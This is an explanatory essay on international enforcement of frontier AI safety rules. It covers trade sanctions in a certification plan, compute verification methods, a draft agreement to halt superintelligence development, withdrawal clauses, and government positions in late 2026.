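Suppose that a developer in a lax state saves 50 million dollars a year by not testing its models. The missing tests leave a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that would do 500 billion dollars of damage in other countries. The expected loss to those countries is

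*0.001 × 500 billion dollars = 500 million dollars a year.*

A rival developer in the importing state pays for the tests and loses customers as a result. The importing state could charge the foreign developer $50 million a year, or let its own developer skip the tests too. The table is based on the assumptions that the two developers are alike and that testing would remove the whole risk.

| What happens | Foreign developer's cost advantage | Expected yearly damage to other countries |
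|---|---|---|
| Importing state does nothing | $50 million | $500 million |
| Foreign developer pays the charge and still skips the tests | None | $500 million |
| Importing state drops its own tests | None | $1 billion |
| Foreign developer starts testing | None | None |

Dropping the tests at home removes the competitive harm but doubles the expected damage. The charge also removes the competitive harm but leaves the expected damage at ten times the amount collected.

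The charge might still persuade the developer to test, but probably not at this level. Suppose the developer sells a billion dollars' worth of services a year, 200 million of it in the importing state, and saves 50 million by not testing. A charge in proportion to that saving would be 5 per cent of sales. The developer would pay 10 million dollars on its sales in the importing state and keep the other 40 million. The charge would have to exceed 25 per cent before testing became cheaper than paying. That goes well beyond offsetting a cost advantage, so the importing state would have to justify it by the danger to its people.

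The case for the sanction also depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. If the chance of disaster were 0.01 per cent, the expected loss would be only 50 million dollars, the same as the saving. If the tests removed only a tenth of the original risk, they would prevent 50 million dollars of expected damage and barely justify their cost. A government can act against a possible catastrophe without exact figures, but it should have some evidence that the required tests would reduce the danger.

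### Holding the leading AI states to the standard

The certification plan does well on own compliance, at least on paper. A state must meet the standards to get a certificate, and in the stronger version certified states must also enforce the restrictions. The plan also provides equal exposure, since any member that falls short can lose its certificate. A lax state cannot defend itself by citing equal availability, because the people at risk have not agreed to the danger and most of them live in countries with no frontier developer.

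The countries with the most advanced AI industries would be both the main judges and the main sources of risk. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization could reserve board seats for them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Without such influence, they might not join. They would also inspect their own developers, and if one of them recommended a standard, the organization might have to consider it without seeing the technical reasons for it.

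Each of these arrangements has a good explanation, but together they would make it very hard for the organization to find that a leading state had failed. Enforcing such a finding would require the other members to give up that state's models and perhaps its chips. The Financial Action Task Force has not grey-listed the United States over gaps in its company ownership rules, and refusing American AI would probably hurt other countries much more than grey-listing the United States would.

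Trager and colleagues recommend a board that also includes technical experts, civil society and countries without frontier AI. This would help if these members had enough votes. Publishing the assessments of leading states and barring a state from voting on its own certificate would help more. Neither measure would make a small country willing to cut itself off from the largest AI suppliers.

### What verification would require

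Conditional compliance is as poorly suited to tests of AI models as it is to factory tests. It is much better suited to limits on how powerful a model can be, because a state that keeps to such a limit alone may fall behind militarily and economically. Baker and colleagues argue that governments may refuse such limits unless they can verify that others are complying.

Inspectors would have to establish that a developer is using its chips as it says and within the rules, and that it has no undeclared chips or data centres. If a data centre's power meters showed that its chips had run at full load for 30 days, but the work its operator had declared would take only 20, the operator would have to account for the other 10 days.

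Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to gather evidence:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do,
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips,
- sensors that measure such things as power use,
- programmes for whistleblowers,
- interviews with staff, and
- national intelligence.

The last three methods are the closest to ready, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and whether they will disclose it. Developers could probably get around the methods based on chips and sensors until engineers solve several technical problems. Verification on this scale could also expose trade secrets or give governments too much power, so the methods would need safeguards. All six methods are meant for operations that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so a smaller project could escape them.

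Verification can show only whether a developer followed a technical rule, so even perfect verification will not make a dangerous model safe if the rule permits it.

Better verification could also make trade restrictions narrower. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, which affects harmless uses as well as military ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that exporters who could check how buyers used the chips might be able to sell to many customers whom countrywide bans now exclude.

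### Objections to the plan

A government with a large AI industry could use certification to keep out foreign competitors. The plan's wording makes this easier, because some passages would ban any goods whose supply chains embody uncertified AI. Read literally, this could cover a water pump whose maker used a foreign model to design a valve. Elsewhere, Trager and colleagues mention only relevant AI products, which is a much safer limit. An agreed standard would also reduce the danger of protectionism, but none exists yet. According to Scholefield and colleagues, recent proposals would start regulating models at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range.

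The organization would also have to lower the threshold over time to control the same danger, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. By one estimate, the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, three years from now 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 27 times as many today. A state could therefore lose its certificate without having weakened any of its rules. For the system to be fair, members would need notice of each change and time to adopt it.

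Poorer countries might be unable to afford a regulator that understands frontier AI. Trager and colleagues propose that the organization monitor developers directly for any state that asks, while the state remains responsible for penalties. Countries would share the cost of experts and secure computers instead of each paying for its own. This addresses the cost well, particularly since a country without large data centres would have few firms to license. It does less to give poorer countries influence, because they would still have to follow standards written mainly by others to buy chips.

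A large uncertified state could also retaliate against goods unrelated to AI. The stronger version of the plan would make this worse for small members, since they could not avoid a trade war by quietly continuing to buy the large state's models. Members could promise to compensate one another for such losses, but that would add to the cost of joining.

The most serious problem is that trade restrictions put the least pressure on the states that matter most. In the earlier example, a developer sells 200 million dollars' worth of services in the importing state. If it makes a profit of 40 million dollars on them, it would rather lose that market than spend 50 million a year on tests. If half its sales were there, at the same rate of profit, losing the market would cost it 100 million dollars, and it would rather test. A country with a huge home market and its own chips is in the first, stronger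 position, while a small country that exports most of its AI is closer to the second.

Trager and colleagues expect certification to become very attractive if most large markets require it. That is plausible for countries that need those markets. But if the United States or China stayed out, the other would probably refuse limits that its main rival ignored.

Like-minded countries could respond by forming a club first. Its members could agree faster and share secrets more easily, but Trager and colleagues warn that outsiders would see the club's standards as less legitimate and be less willing to follow them. The club could still protect its members from unsafe imports while the larger states negotiated.

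### The draft agreement on superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose starting with the two largest AI powers instead of trying to pressure them from outside. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) a threat to human survival. Their draft agreement would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

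The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research that would make powerful models cheaper to train.

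The trade rules would normally allow AI chip sales between members but not to non-members. Members would need the governing council's agreement to send chip-making machines even to each other, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though Scher and colleagues say that members could end this access as well.

A country that broke the rules could face economic sanctions. If sanctions failed, or in an emergency, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved. A government willing to accept a tariff might give in to that threat, so the draft has much more leverage than the certification plan. It also needs a far stronger justification. The general law of countermeasures does not permit force, and the draft relies on self-defence, which is difficult to claim against a data centre that has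 not been used in an attack.

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the council, and each would have a veto. If China exceeded the training limit, it could block both an inspection of its own facilities and a formal finding against itself. The United States could rely on its own intelligence and respond without the council's approval, and China could do the same if the United States cheated. Each would therefore hold the other to the rules mainly by threatening it.

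Other members would have much less protection, and the council could even amend the agreement without their consent. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where power over AI lies, and that governments would join once they understood the danger. That may be true, but members would not be equally exposed to sanctions. A small member that broke the training limit would face sanctions from the council, while the two states most able to build superintelligence could each veto sanctions against themselves.

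### Leaving or ending an agreement

A sanction meant to enforce a limit on AI should end when the limit is no longer needed, and negotiators would have to decide how to recognise that point. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specified when it would have achieved its purpose and would end. He then judged several possible conditions for relaxing a limit on computing power:

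| Condition for relaxing the limit or leaving | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No recent AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Enough progress in safety research and preparation | High | Medium | Medium |

A fixed date is easy to check, but developers could use the waiting period to get ready to rush ahead once it ended. A condition based on safety progress would reflect the danger better, but experts do not yet agree on how much progress would be enough.

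Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organization works out the conditions. If the members cannot agree on them, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave on four months' notice. He chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. If an outside country obtained enough chips and began to build, members would need to be free to compete before it caught up.

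Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or destroy its large chip clusters. The proposals differ partly because Finke worries more that states will refuse to join, or will cheat, if they cannot leave, while Scher and colleagues worry more that a state will leave to build superintelligence. Finke says he would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, so the two positions are closer than the difference in notice periods makes them appear.

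Four months would leave little time for trade pressure to work, since even the EU–UK rebalancing procedure can take eleven weeks. Members would have to agree on sanctions in advance to deter a sudden departure.

### Government positions in late 2026

No government has adopted the certification plan or the draft agreement on superintelligence. The European Union has the clearest power to restrict market access for unsafe models. Its AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, as Scholefield and colleagues note. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026.

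The Act's requirements apply to the model and its developer, whatever country they come from. A careful developer from a country with lax safety rules can therefore sell in Europe. The Act puts little pressure on that country's government to regulate developers that never sell in Europe.

The United States has so far taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It could improve safety if the companies comply, but it would not by itself qualify the United States for a certificate under the 2023 plan, which requires states to put the standards into law.

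A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Scher and colleagues had recommended hotlines between the two governments as an early step towards the agreement they proposed. Such talks can reduce misunderstandings, but they set no minimum standard that either country could enforce against the other.

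The United States, meanwhile, has threatened trade penalties over strict rules. In August 2025 President Trump wrote on Truth Social that countries with digital taxes or regulations that discriminated against American technology companies would face additional tariffs and limits on buying American chips. The certification plan would use the same tools against lax countries. A country that blocked an American model because the model had not passed a safety test could face a higher tariff on its cars.
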